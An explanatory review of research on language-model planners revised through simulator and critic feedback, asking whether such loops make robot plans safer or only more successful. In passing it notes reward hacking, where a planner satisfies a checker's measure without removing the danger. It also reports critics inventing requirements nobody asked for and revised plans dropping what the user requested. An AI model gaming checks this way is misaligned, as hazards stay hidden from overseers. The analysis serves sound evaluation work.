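# Do simulator feedback loops make language-model planners safer, or only more successful?

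## What is a simulator feedback loop, and what would count as a safety gain?

In a simulator feedback loop, a language model writes a sequence of actions for a robot or software agent, a program runs the sequence in a simulated world, and the language model revises it to fix any faults that appeared. This repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Most of the direct evidence about these loops comes from simulated household tasks, such as putting things in fridges, slicing vegetables and cleaning sinks, with some demonstrations on real robot arms.

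The *planner* is the language model that writes and revises the actions in a plan. The *simulator* runs the plan and reports the resulting states and errors. A *critic* is a language model that comments on the plan or its simulated outcome. The *checker* accepts or rejects the plan, and can be a simulator test, a set of formal rules, a critic, or some mixture of these. A *round* is one cycle of proposing a plan, checking it and returning feedback.

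Descriptions of these loops can conflate success with safety. *Teaching a robot its limits to complete open-ended tasks safely*, MIT CSAIL's account of a system called PRoC3S, describes a simulator that checks whether a plan is "safe and realistic", but the language model writes another plan when the robot cannot carry out the current one. The two properties overlap, since a collision with an obstacle is both a failed motion and a hazard. But a plan to pick up a block beyond the arm's reach is infeasible and harmless, while a plan to slice an onion next to somebody's hand may be feasible and dangerous.

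### Origins

Early language-model planners for robots assumed that each step would succeed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) dropped that assumption by adding success reports, scene descriptions and human answers to the planner's prompt while the robot worked. Two 2023 papers developed the revision part of this method. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model drafted an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, without a simulator. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model turned a bare score into a written lesson to use in its next attempt at the task. *SayPlan* (Rana, Haviland and colleagues, 2023) ran the whole plan through a simulated building before the robot moved, and returned the errors as text. These papers measured task completion, executability and output quality. Task success is also the headline measure in *Grounding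 LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024), whose planner works from raw simulator and controller errors.

### The loop as an algorithm

With a limit of K rounds, the procedure comes to this:

```
history ← empty
repeat up to K times:
    plan ← planner(task, starting state, history)          propose
    trace ← simulator(plan, starting state)                simulate
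    verdict, feedback ← checker(task, plan, trace)         check
    if verdict is "accept": return plan                    stop
    add plan and feedback to history                       revise next time
return "no accepted plan"
```

K is small in practice. Rana and colleagues allowed five replanning steps, and Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four iterations. Designs differ in how much history they keep. Self-Refine's prompt includes all earlier drafts and the comments on them, while a Reflexion agent usually keeps only its last one to three lessons.

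Self-Refine outputs its latest draft when the iterations run out, even if the feedback still identifies problems. That is reasonable for an essay, but less so for a robot handling a knife. *CoPAL* (Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues, 2023), a planning system for robot manipulation, instead abandons the task after five failed cycles and informs the user. Such a loop both revises plans and blocks them, so if it turns out safer than a single attempt, either the revision or the blocking could be responsible.

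### What a checker tests, and what it sends back

Nothing in the algorithm itself concerns safety. It can make plans safer only if the checker tests for something that affects safety, and much of what checkers test is unrelated to it.

The most common test checks *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an action can happen. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds a simulator from a robot's scan of a room, and it lists the preconditions for each skill. To pick up an object or open a door, the robot must be nearby with its hand free. To put an object into a container, it must be holding the object and standing nearby, and the container must be open. Joublin and colleagues add physical tests, in which a simulated motion fails if the arm hits a joint limit or an obstacle, or if the object is out of reach.

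A plan can meet every precondition and still fail to achieve its goal, so a checker may also examine the *goal state*. Rana and colleagues score the two separately, as executability and correctness, and note that neither implies the other. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' tasks, the planner had to put a bell pepper in a cooler, but one plan ran to the end and left the pepper on the lid.

*Hazard rules* deal with harm. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) treats them as a restriction on actions. In each state only some of the available actions are safe, and a safe plan uses only those and ends in a state free of hazards. This gives two kinds of rule, which *EMBGuard* (2026) distinguishes when describing an existing benchmark of 161 household scenarios. A process rule applies before each step. For example, if an electric blender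 is lying in the sink that the robot has to clean, the robot must move it to the countertop before the risky step. A termination rule applies only to the final state.

Somebody has to write such rules in advance, whereas a critic can flag dangers that nobody listed. Gauthier and colleagues give their critic the task and a text summary of what changed in the simulated room, and it returns Unsafe, Incorrect or Correct, with a reason. In one case, it flagged a knife that had ended up about 0.75 metres from a person as too close for cutting. The critic also occasionally invents a requirement. In a block-stacking task, it twice rejected a plan on the grounds that the tower belonged inside a box, which the instructions had never mentioned.

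Checkers also vary in how much feedback they return. Some return only pass or fail. Others name the first action that failed, as in SayPlan's message "cannot pick banana", which leaves the planner to work out whether the robot's hand was full, the robot was in the wrong place or the fridge was shut. Others name the violated rule. CoPAL's more detailed messages state which command failed, why it failed and how to fix it, and in CoPAL's experiments this extra detail reduced the number of replans. Detailed feedback also reveals exactly what the checker measures, which matters if a planner can satisfy the measurement without removing the danger (*reward hacking*). A checker that only blocks plans, without explaining why, is a *gate*.

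### Before execution or during it

A simulator feedback loop revises a plan before the robot carries it out. SayPlan and PerceptTwin both work this way, and a knife dropped in simulation does no harm. Inner Monologue replans during execution, after a failure has happened. If the gripper misses a block, the robot can try again, but if it has knocked a pan of hot oil off the stove, a new plan can only deal with the spill.

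One advantage of replanning is that it responds to the room as it is now. A simulated check is only as current as the map it uses, and Rana and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes objects stay where they were when mapped. Reflexion is harder to classify. Its agent makes a whole attempt, fails, writes down a lesson, and starts again in a reset environment. This counts as revision before execution only if the environment is a simulator, because a real kitchen can't be reset. Some systems do both. CoPAL, for example, combines simulated checks with feedback from run-time errors on the real robot.

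### A mug, a fridge and one arm

The task "place the mug in the fridge" comes from a study in which Gauthier and colleagues asked people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. Most people can pick up the mug and then open the door with the other hand, but a robot with one arm has to open the door first. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people easily overlook this out of habit. They suggest that language models, which learn from human data, may have a similar bias, because their planner's first attempts at the bell pepper task failed mainly on preconditions. An illustrative run of the mug task, using the preconditions in their simulator, goes as follows.

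In round 1, the planner proposes five actions: go to the mug, pick up the mug, go to the fridge, open the fridge, and put the mug in the fridge. The simulator runs the first three, stops at the fourth, and returns the feedback "cannot open fridge: hand is not free".

In round 2, the planner proposes to go to the fridge, open it, go to the mug, pick it up, go back to the fridge, and put the mug inside. Every precondition holds and the mug ends up in the fridge, so the checker accepts the plan.

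The error message helped fix the plan so that it completed the task, but it contained no information about harm. Its wording would have been the same with boiling water in the mug. In a real kitchen, the round 1 plan would leave a robot standing at a closed fridge with a mug in its hand, which is useless but harmless. The round 2 plan would deliver the mug and leave the fridge door open. If an open door counts as a hazard, because food spoils or a child walks into the edge, then the feedback has turned a safe failure into an *unsafe success*, a completed task with at least one hazard on the way or at the end.

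Suppose we add a termination rule that the fridge door must be closed when the plan ends. The checker rejects the plan from round 2 and reports which rule it broke. In round 3 the planner adds one action, closing the fridge, which the robot can do because its hand is free again. Now suppose a process rule forbids leaving the door open while the robot is elsewhere. The plan from round 3 breaks this rule when the robot walks off to fetch the mug, and adding an action at the end can't fix that. The planner has to reorder the job so that the robot carries the mug over, sets it down on the counter beside the fridge, opens the door, picks up the mug again, puts it in, and closes the door.

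CoPAL would handle part of this without calling the language model. When a plan puts something into a closed container, a hand-written repair rule adds steps to open the container first and close it afterwards. The door would end up closed because a programmer included that step, without any hazard rule.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Every task ends in one of four ways:

| | No hazard occurred | A hazard occurred |
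|---|---|---|
| **Completed** | *a*: safe success | *b*: unsafe success |
| **Failed** | *c*: safe failure | *d*: unsafe failure |

Let N = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* be the number of tasks. Then:

- success rate = (*a* + *b*) / N
- safety rate = (*a* + *c*) / N
- safe success rate = *a* / N
- safe share of successes = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The safe success rate is therefore the success rate multiplied by the safe share of successes.

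Published measures map onto these cells, but the names vary, and some papers call *a* / N the safety rate. *IS-Bench* (2025), which tests household agents in simulation, reports both the success rate regardless of safety violations and the safe success rate. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) sorts its long tasks into completed and safe, completed but unsafe, and incomplete. The last category merges *c* with *d*, so a robot that gave up without causing harm scores the same as one that started a fire before giving up. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate, the safety rate and *b* / N. It tests robot control policies in simulation, without a language-model planner that revises its plans, but its results show that cell *b* can be large. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

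These invented counts show how the rates can mislead. The first column is a planner without a loop. The next two are the same planner on the same 100 tasks, each with a different imaginary loop, and the last is a planner that does nothing.

| Out of 100 tasks | No loop | Loop A | Loop B | Idle planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe successes (*a*) | 30 | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Unsafe successes (*b*) | 10 | 24 | 15 | 0 |
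| Safe failures (*c*) | 50 | 22 | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe failures (*d*) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Success rate | 40% | 72% | 75% | 0% |
| Safety rate | 80% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Safe success rate | 30% | 48% | 60% | 0% |
| Safe share of successes | 75% | 67% | 80% | undefined |

Loop A raises the safe success rate by 18 points, but it also raises the number of unsafe successes from 10 to 24. A paper could still report the 18-point gain as a safety improvement. The safe success rate equals the success rate minus *b* / N, so it rises whenever successes increase by more than unsafe successes do. Here successes increased by 32 and unsafe successes by 14.

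The idle planner has a perfect safety rate because it never touches anything. A planner that refuses every request, or whose plans all crash on the first action, would score the same. The rate of unsafe success can also be low because a planner often fails. Among the tabletop policies that Fan and colleagues tested, an older model called OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe success, 10.8%, largely because many of its unsafe runs were also failures. Its safety rate was 77.4%, so about another 12% of its runs involved a violation but did not complete the task.

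Loop B is harder to judge. It doubles the safe success rate and raises the safe share of successes, while the safety rate is unchanged. These results could occur without any task changing from unsafe to safe, if 30 safe failures became safe successes, 5 unsafe failures became unsafe successes, and all other outcomes stayed the same. The planner would have finished more tasks, most of which it was already handling safely. If the same chores are requested each day, Loop B reduces hazards per completed chore but not hazards per day.

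A safety gain in the strict sense requires the total number of unsafe runs, *b* + *d*, to fall on the same set of tasks while *a*, the number of safe completions, does not fall. The second condition rules out a planner that avoids hazards by doing nothing. In the fridge example, the task went from *c* to *b* to *a* over three rounds, and only the move from *b* to *a* made the outcome safer. Comparing the first round with the third would show only a success gain, with one more safe completion and the same number of hazards.

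The four counts depend on which rules are listed. Fan and colleagues define their safety rate as compliance with the rules that apply to a task, not as certified physical safety. The counts also ignore severity. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, a touch of 201 newtons and a blow of 500 are both violations, so a loop that softened every such blow to 201 newtons would leave all four rates unchanged. For this reason, Fan and colleagues add a separate score for how far the worst violation exceeds its limit.

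## Does repeated revision make plans succeed more often?

In most of the experiments below, a language model that can try again after a failed check completes more tasks than the same model with one draft. Researchers disagree about whether the extra successes come from the feedback on the failed plan or from having several attempts and a checker that recognises a good one. Few of the figures here involve household robots, because most researchers who have tried to separate these causes worked with block-stacking puzzles, delivery problems, web pages or mathematics.

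### The dispute over self-critique

Many of the experiments use Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research. A mechanical hand must rearrange blocks into specified stacks, moving one block at a time and lifting only blocks with nothing on top. Researchers write such puzzles in PDDL, a formal language that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. A program called VAL can step through a plan and report the first action whose preconditions fail, or the goals that the plan leaves unmet. VAL is a *sound* checker, meaning that it passes a plan only if it obeys the written rules and reaches the goal.

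Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 of these puzzles. With one draft per puzzle, it solved 40. GPT-4 then also served as the critic for up to 15 rounds per puzzle. In each round, the critic received the rules, the puzzle and the plan, judged whether the plan was valid, and explained any fault. GPT-4 solved 55 puzzles this way, and 88 when VAL replaced it as the critic.

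The critic was far too lenient. It accepted 38 of the 45 wrong plans that the self-critique loop ended with, and rejected only one of the 55 correct plans.

Valmeekam and colleagues also varied the amount of detail in VAL's feedback, using 50 puzzles. The success rate was 74% when the feedback said only whether the plan was valid, and 86% when it included either the first error or every error. They concluded that the detail made little difference, but 50 puzzles are too few to reliably distinguish a 12-point advantage from none.

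In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the test to four problems, with 100 instances of each. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the action names in Blocksworld with unrelated words, such as "succumb". In the Game of 24, the model must write an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers. In graph colouring, it must colour each point in a network so that no two linked points match. They also added a *redrawing* arm, in which GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, without history or feedback, until a draft passed the sound checker. The table gives the percentage of instances solved.

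| | Single draft | Self-critique | Sound checker, bare verdict | Sound checker, first error named | 15 redraws | 25 redraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique made three of the four results worse. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, the critic was too strict. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans, so the loop discarded right answers and went on to wrong ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, the critic accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans, a much lower proportion than the 38 of 45 accepted in 2023. The two figures are compatible because the 2023 one covers only the plans on which the loop ended, and a loop ends when its critic accepts a plan.

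Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as both planner and critic, for up to ten rounds, with no outside checker. Success rose from 49.8% to 89.3% on the same kind of Blocksworld puzzle, and from 18.9% to 32.8% on a harder set of logistics tasks, in which trucks and planes deliver up to eight packages among four cities. When they ran the loop with VAL's feedback, success rose to 91.5% and 38.8% respectively. The model's imperfect self-critique therefore achieved about 95% of that gain in Blocksworld and 70% in the harder logistics tasks.

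Gemini 1.5 Pro was a newer model than the GPT-4 used in the earlier experiments, and it planned from PDDL with 16 worked examples, whereas GPT-4 had planned from a plain English description with one. The 2023 critic had the rules but could write its critique in any form. Bohnet and colleagues instead told their critic to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them against the current state, and write out the resulting state. In the strongest version, the critic was also given eight worked critiques to imitate, and the verdict was decided by a vote across five separate critiques.

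An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, tested these changes on 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles with up to seven blocks. The full version solved 57.1% on the first draft and 84.6% after ten rounds of critique. It reached 79.7% without voting, and 79.5% without voting or the worked critiques. Removing the list of preconditions from the critic's prompt reduced this to 74.4%, and removing the three-step procedure reduced it to 64.0%. When the prompt no longer asked the critic to verify each action, the loop ended at 57.5%, barely above its first draft of 56.1%.

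So nearly all of the gain depended on making the critic trace the plan state by state, as a simulator would, but in prose. The gain also depended on the model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each improved by more than 21 points on Blocksworld, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

This shows that a capable model with careful instructions can check its own plans in a small formal world, so the 2023 conclusion was too general. But it remains unclear whether the criticism improves the next plan. A critic that can identify a good plan will raise the success rate even if the planner does not use the rest of its feedback, because the loop continues until the planner produces a good plan.

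### More attempts or better ones?

Suppose a planner writes each draft from scratch, with probability *p* of solving the task, and a sound checker stops it at the first draft that works. The probability of solving the task within *k* drafts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.2, redrafting without feedback raises the success rate from 20% to 67% in five rounds, so the same rise in a feedback loop isn't evidence that the feedback helps.

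For this reason, a loop should be compared with redrawing, with the same checker accepting or rejecting each plan, because a single draft is too weak a baseline. The two arms should also use the same amount of compute. An equal number of rounds does not guarantee this, because a revising planner's prompt includes the history and so usually grows with every round. If the original prompt has P tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and each failed plan with its feedback adds F, then K rounds of revision use KP + F × K(K − 1)/2 prompt tokens, while K redraws use KP. In an invented case with P = 1,000 and F = 200, fifteen rounds of revision use 36,000 prompt tokens, enough for 36 redraws.

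Stechly and colleagues included 25 redraws because of this difference in cost. In three of their four problems, 25 redraws solved more instances than 15 rounds of feedback did. The checker was essential, since choosing the most common of 15 answers without a check did only about as well as a single draft.

Blocksworld is the exception, and it matters for robots. Naming the first error led to 87% success, compared with 72% for 25 redraws and 60% for a bare verdict. Stechly and colleagues describe the differences between levels of feedback as very small, which does not fit this row of their table. Naming the error probably helps here because a message about an unmet precondition points to a specific missing step, as "hand is not free" did in the mug example. Learning that an expression came to 12 instead of 24 gives less of a clue about what to try next. The advantage disappears in Mystery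 Blocksworld even though the messages have the same form, perhaps because the model can't connect the strange names to anything it knows about stacking blocks.

In Blocksworld, revising with only a pass-or-fail verdict also succeeded less often than redrawing the plan 15 times, 60% against 68%. This may be because a planner tends to write a similar plan when the failed one is still in the prompt, while a fresh draft is more likely to differ.

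Newer comparisons outside robotics suggest that feedback adds little to the benefit of extra attempts. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave three models six attempts at tasks on web pages, and compared plain retries with three methods, including Reflexion, that carry written lessons from one attempt to the next. None of the three beat plain retries in every combination of model and task set. Reflexion was ahead in four of the six combinations. Another method, ACE, was ahead in five, but in the sixth it scored 45%, against 50% for plain retries.

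In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a model proposes numerical methods and a program tests them. The program accepted 20 of the 42 proposals that revised a failed one (48%) and 25 of the 55 that started afresh (45%), so revision succeeded about as often as starting over.

Revision without any outside check does no better than a majority vote over independent answers when both use the same amount of computation. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) built a method for mathematics problems that revises an answer until it stops changing, then uses the remaining computation to generate new answers. The method matched the majority vote on three of five benchmarks and scored lower on the other two, by up to 7.3 points.

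### What the content of the feedback adds

Planning papers from 2026 mostly use stronger models and external checkers. Several include ablations, which vary in how well they isolate the effect of feedback.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, turn VAL's error reports into written instructions for the planner. They also run a program that infers from the actions which goal the plan seems to serve, and they report any mismatch with the real goal. With up to five rounds of this feedback, GPT-4o's success rate on Blocksworld rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. In their ablation, removing the feedback but keeping a plain-English translation of the PDDL rules gives 55.0%, so feedback accounts for 14.5 points. Removing the translation as well gives an unaided baseline of 53.3%, but that baseline is 35.5% in the main comparison, so the size of the total gain is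 uncertain. They did not test repeated attempts without feedback, and five attempts could account for much of the 14.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 solved between 94% and 99% of the puzzles unaided, so feedback could add little.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use feedback to repair a task description. Their language model translates an English task into PDDL, and a conventional planning program searches for the plan. If the description can't be parsed or no plan exists, the model receives the diagnosis and makes small edits, up to five times. A typical fault is a missing road between two places, which leaves a delivery truck unable to move.

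Their ablation compares three versions of each model: the original, one fine-tuned on correct translations, and the fine-tuned one with repair. For Llama 3.1 8B, the planning program could solve 9.7%, 80.1% and 80.7% of the descriptions, respectively, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement and repair added only 0.6 points. Repair added 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. It added more for GPT-OSS-20B, 7.9 points, mainly because fine-tuning had made that model worse.

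These percentages also exclude descriptions that could not be parsed. Under the paper's definitions, Llama's percentage across all tasks went from 68.6% before repair to 68.5% after. A solvable description may still describe the wrong task, so even this measure is less strict than a success rate.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the content of feedback matters. Its system plans for teams of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms. The language model writes a task plan and formal rules about order and timing, and the system checks whether they contradict each other. A control program then tries to compute motions that carry out the plan, using a model of how each machine moves. If the program fails, it reports the broken rule and the tasks responsible, and the language model writes a new plan.

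In one example, two trucks must drive in parallel to their destinations within 20 seconds, staying at least a metre apart, before an arm unloads them. The first plan starts the unloading while the trucks are still moving, which the early check catches. The second sends the trucks along straight routes that cross, and both reach the crossing at the same time. After a report that this breaks the distance rule, the third plan sends one truck on a detour of about 37 metres, which takes too long at one metre per second. After another report, the next plan gives each truck a 20-metre route and has them use the shared stretch at different times.

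The ablation has three reduced versions. One omits the early check. Another keeps the replanning but replaces the detailed report with a notice that an error has occurred. The last ends the run as soon as the control program fails. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 140 runs.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.4 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| No early check | 73.6 | 73.6 | 78.6 |
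| Bare error notice | 65.0 | 63.6 | 58.6 |
| No replanning | 42.1 | 54.3 | 50.0 |

Further attempts with no explanation add 23 points for DeepSeek and 9 for each of the others (the difference between the bottom two rows). Replacing the bare notice with the detailed report adds another 11 points for DeepSeek, 24 for GPT-5 and 23 for Qwen. The 11-point gain is only just larger than chance would explain, but the other two are much larger than that. The early check made a clear difference only for GPT-5.

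The contrast was sharpest in the scene with the trucks and the arm, where Qwen succeeded in none of its 20 runs with a bare notice and in 19 of 20 with the full reports. This is plausible because a plan whose routes collide looks correct when written out, and a bare notice does not indicate that geometry is the problem.

Even so, this is not quite a comparison with drawing a new plan from scratch, because the bare notice is added to the planner's existing prompt. In Blocksworld, starting afresh worked better than receiving only a verdict. Dai and colleagues also gave every version the same limits on rounds but did not equalize their computing budgets.

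In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which part of an error message helps an agent correct its mistakes. Their agents played 50 text-based games with a cap of four model calls. The full message gave the location of the fault, the value found there, and a list of alternatives that the game would accept. Compared with raw error messages, it raised success by 44 points for one small model and 42 for another. Without the list, success was close to what it was with raw messages. In these games, then, the useful part of the feedback was the list of alternatives, which gave the agent part of the answer.

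*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with a conflicting result. Removing the detailed numbers from the feedback and leaving only the verdict made no visible difference, but with only three runs, the experiment could have missed a large effect.

The experiments suggest that feedback helps more than extra attempts when it rules out most of the wrong next steps, provided the planner can understand it. Messages from a household simulator about a full hand or a closed door should often meet both conditions, but this is an inference from the Blocksworld and truck experiments. A household experiment could test it directly by including a comparison group in which the planner generates new plans without feedback.

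### Why later rounds add less

Most of the gain usually comes from the first one or two rounds of revision. Bohnet and colleagues found that a large part of the improvement came in the first round, although success kept rising slowly up to the tenth. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which uses a trained critic to guide revisions in mathematics, also reports its main gains in the first one or two rounds.

Redrawing plans without feedback produces this same pattern, so it need not mean that a planner is quickly absorbing feedback. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the easy ones are solved first. Suppose half the tasks have a 75% chance of success on each fresh draft and the other half have a 5% chance. One draft solves 40% of the tasks, two solve 52%, three solve 56% and four solve 59%. Gains also shrank when Stechly and colleagues redrew plans for Blocksworld puzzles. Fifteen drafts solved 68% of the puzzles,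 and another ten added only 4 points. If every puzzle had had the same 40% chance of success on each draft, the first 15 would have solved almost all of them.

Some papers measure how quickly a loop settles rather than how quickly it succeeds. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used one language model to criticise household action sequences recorded from people and another to revise them. A sequence settles when the critic finds no more errors, so a lenient critic makes a loop settle faster. In this study, 62% of the sequences had settled by the first round, 89% by the second and 96.5% by the third. But with DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, the loop found only 62% to 68% of the errors that human annotators had marked.

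Later rounds of revision can also lower performance. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), GPT-3.5 checked and revised its own answers to nine sets of reasoning problems, and its average score fell from 52.2% after two rounds to 50.4% after three. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), agents refined their plans twice using feedback from earlier runs. GPT-5 improved both times, while another model, Kimi, improved after the first refinement and got slightly worse after the second.

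Even with a sound checker, revision can break a workable plan if the loop continues after finding one. Zhang and colleagues compared stopping at the first workable plan with continuing until the plan was also the shortest possible. Continuing raised the share of plans that were the shortest possible from 50.7% to 54.7%, but it lowered the share of workable plans from 71.3% to 63.2% because some revisions broke workable plans. A loop can avoid this loss by keeping the best plan so far and returning it.

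### Success in these studies and safety

None of the planning studies above reports a separate safety rate. In Blocksworld and the standard logistics tasks, an action can be illegal but never harmful, so there are no unsafe successes to count. Jiang and colleagues use "secure" in their title, but they measure whether descriptions can be parsed and solved, and how closely they match the reference.

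Dai and colleagues come closest to measuring safety, because they counted a plan as a failure if it brought the trucks within a metre of each other. But they also counted missed deadlines and misunderstood instructions as failures, and combined them all into one success rate. GPT-5's rate rose from 54.3% without replanning to 87.9% with the full system, and prevented collisions could account for much of that rise or very little.

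Some of the failures were physically safe. After a collision report, the language model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. The control program accepted the new plan, but it no longer did what the user had requested.

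## Does repeated revision make plans safer?

Repeated revision sometimes makes plans safer, though less often than published safety scores suggest. In the most direct test, on simulated household tasks, feedback from a critic helped planners complete more tasks safely, but in most comparisons the number they completed unsafely did not fall. Plans became clearly safer in some experiments where a model revised them specifically to remove hazards. Even with this kind of revision, some models completed fewer tasks and a few became less safe.

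### Scoring safety separately from success

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) has separate success and safety criteria for 150 household tasks. A hundred of the tasks run in VirtualHome, a simulator that models a home as a network of objects and their states. The other 50, taken from the existing BEHAVIOR-100 collection of chores, run in a second simulator. In one VirtualHome task, the robot has to make toast and put it on a plate. It succeeds if the bread ends up on the plate, and does so safely if the toaster is off at the end. In a BEHAVIOR task, the robot cleans a stove, and the safety criteria include a closed cabinet and a sink that isn't running. The benchmark checks only the state of the home when the plan ends.

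The main planners were GPT-4.1-Mini and Qwen3-32B. In the simplest arm, the planner wrote a whole plan in one go. In the stepwise arms, it received the simulator's response to each action before choosing the next. One stepwise method, ReAct, has the planner write a short thought before each action. Two further arms added one to three rounds of replanning to ReAct. In one, the planner critiqued its own failed attempt, as in Reflexion, and in the other, a stronger model, GPT-4.1, critiqued it.

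Sadhu and colleagues' macro safety rate is a safe success rate, the percentage of plans that complete the task both successfully and safely. Their definition counts only executable plans, but the published numbers fit a denominator of all tasks. For example, GPT-4.1-Mini wrote an executable one-go plan for 13 of the 100 VirtualHome tasks, and its success rate was 10%, which would be 1.3 tasks out of 13.

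A second figure, the micro safety rate, counts individual safety criteria and also depends on success. With ReAct, GPT-4.1-Mini completed 60% of the BEHAVIOR tasks, all of them safely, but its micro safety rate was 56%. The rate would have been 100% if it covered only completed tasks, so criteria in unfinished tasks apparently count as unmet. Both safety figures can therefore rise simply because a planner finishes more tasks.

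### More completed tasks, but no fewer unsafe ones

The success rate and the macro safety rate cover the same tasks, so subtracting the safety rate from the success rate gives the unsafe successes. The table includes ReAct and the three critic rounds. Each cell gives the number of tasks completed, the number completed safely, and the difference.

| | ReAct alone | 1 critic round | 2 critic rounds | 3 critic rounds |
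|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini, VirtualHome (100 tasks) | 47 / 30 / **17** | 54 / 38 / **16** | 54 / 38 / **16** | 56 / 39 / **17** |
| Qwen3-32B, VirtualHome (100 tasks) | 46 / 26 / **20** | 55 / 31 / **24** | 58 / 33 / **25** | 58 / 33 / **25** |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, BEHAVIOR (50 tasks) | 30 / 30 / **0** | 39 / 37 / **2** | 41 / 38 / **3** | 42 / 39 / **3** |
| Qwen3-32B, BEHAVIOR (50 tasks) | 22 / 21 / **1** | 30 / 28 / **2** | 33 / 30 / **3** | 35 / 29 / **6** |

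On VirtualHome, GPT-4.1-Mini's reported safety rate rose from 30% to 39%, but the number of unsafe successes was 17 before and after. The safe share of its successes rose from 64% to 70%. Qwen3-32B's reported safety rate rose from 26% to 33%, but its unsafe successes rose from 20 to 25, and the safe share of its successes stayed at 57%.

The numbers are small, especially on BEHAVIOR, where one task equals two percentage points. If we treat the arms as independent samples, none of the increases in unsafe successes would be statistically significant by conventional standards, so the table doesn't establish that the critic made unsafe successes more common. It does show that the "safety rate" can rise a lot without any visible fall in unsafe successes.

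After three rounds of criticizing its own attempts, Qwen3-32B had completed 29 BEHAVIOR tasks, all safely. With the stronger critic it completed 35, but the number completed safely was still 29.

The largest change came from the simulator's step-by-step responses, before any critic was involved. On VirtualHome, GPT-4.1-Mini completed 10 tasks when it planned in one go and 42 when it saw the result of each action. Safe successes rose from 8 to 24, and unsafe successes from 2 to 18. Qwen3-32B's unsafe successes rose from 3 to 16. Planning in one go led to few unsafe successes because it led to few successes of any kind. On BEHAVIOR, both planners completed more tasks when they planned step by step, and neither had more than two unsafe successes with either method.

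The extra completions may also include harder tasks, which are less likely to end safely. Sadhu and colleagues report GPT-4.1-Mini's results by difficulty after one critic round on the 70 VirtualHome tasks with ordinary instructions. Their percentages work out to 14 safe completions out of 17 on easy tasks, 18 out of 27 on medium tasks, and 4 out of 8 on hard tasks. If revision mostly adds completions on harder tasks, the number of unsafe successes can rise even if the planner is no more likely to act unsafely on tasks of the same difficulty.

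GPT-4.1, a stronger planner, had much the same problem. With ReAct, it completed 58 VirtualHome tasks, 18 of them unsafely. After a round of self-criticism, it completed 60, 19 of them unsafely.

Planning ability can raise a combined score in other benchmarks too. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compares models rather than feedback loops. If models have a similar share of safe plans among their feasible ones, the number of safe plans mostly depends on how many feasible plans each model can write. But that share varied widely among the five models that almost always wrote feasible plans, from 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81.4% for GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting.

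VestaBench does not report hazards in failed runs, so its results don't show whether the total number of hazardous runs fell. This matters most for the other 30 VirtualHome tasks, which give harmful instructions that the model should refuse, such as cleaning a computer with dishwashing liquid. GPT-4.1-Mini's totals after one critic round imply that it handled only 2 of these 30 correctly. The other 28 count as failures, so any hazards in them are not reported, even though a robot that followed the cleaning instruction would have ruined the computer.

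### What the critic knew about hazards

In the prompt for the VirtualHome tasks, Sadhu and colleagues told the critic to ensure that the plan was safe but listed no hazards. Nearly all the specific guidance concerned whether a plan would work: the robot must walk to an object before touching it, use the right objects, and never wait twice in a row. The critic had one or two lines to explain what had gone wrong. The planner's prompt, by contrast, contained ten safety rules, such as switching appliances off at the end and keeping liquids away from electronics.

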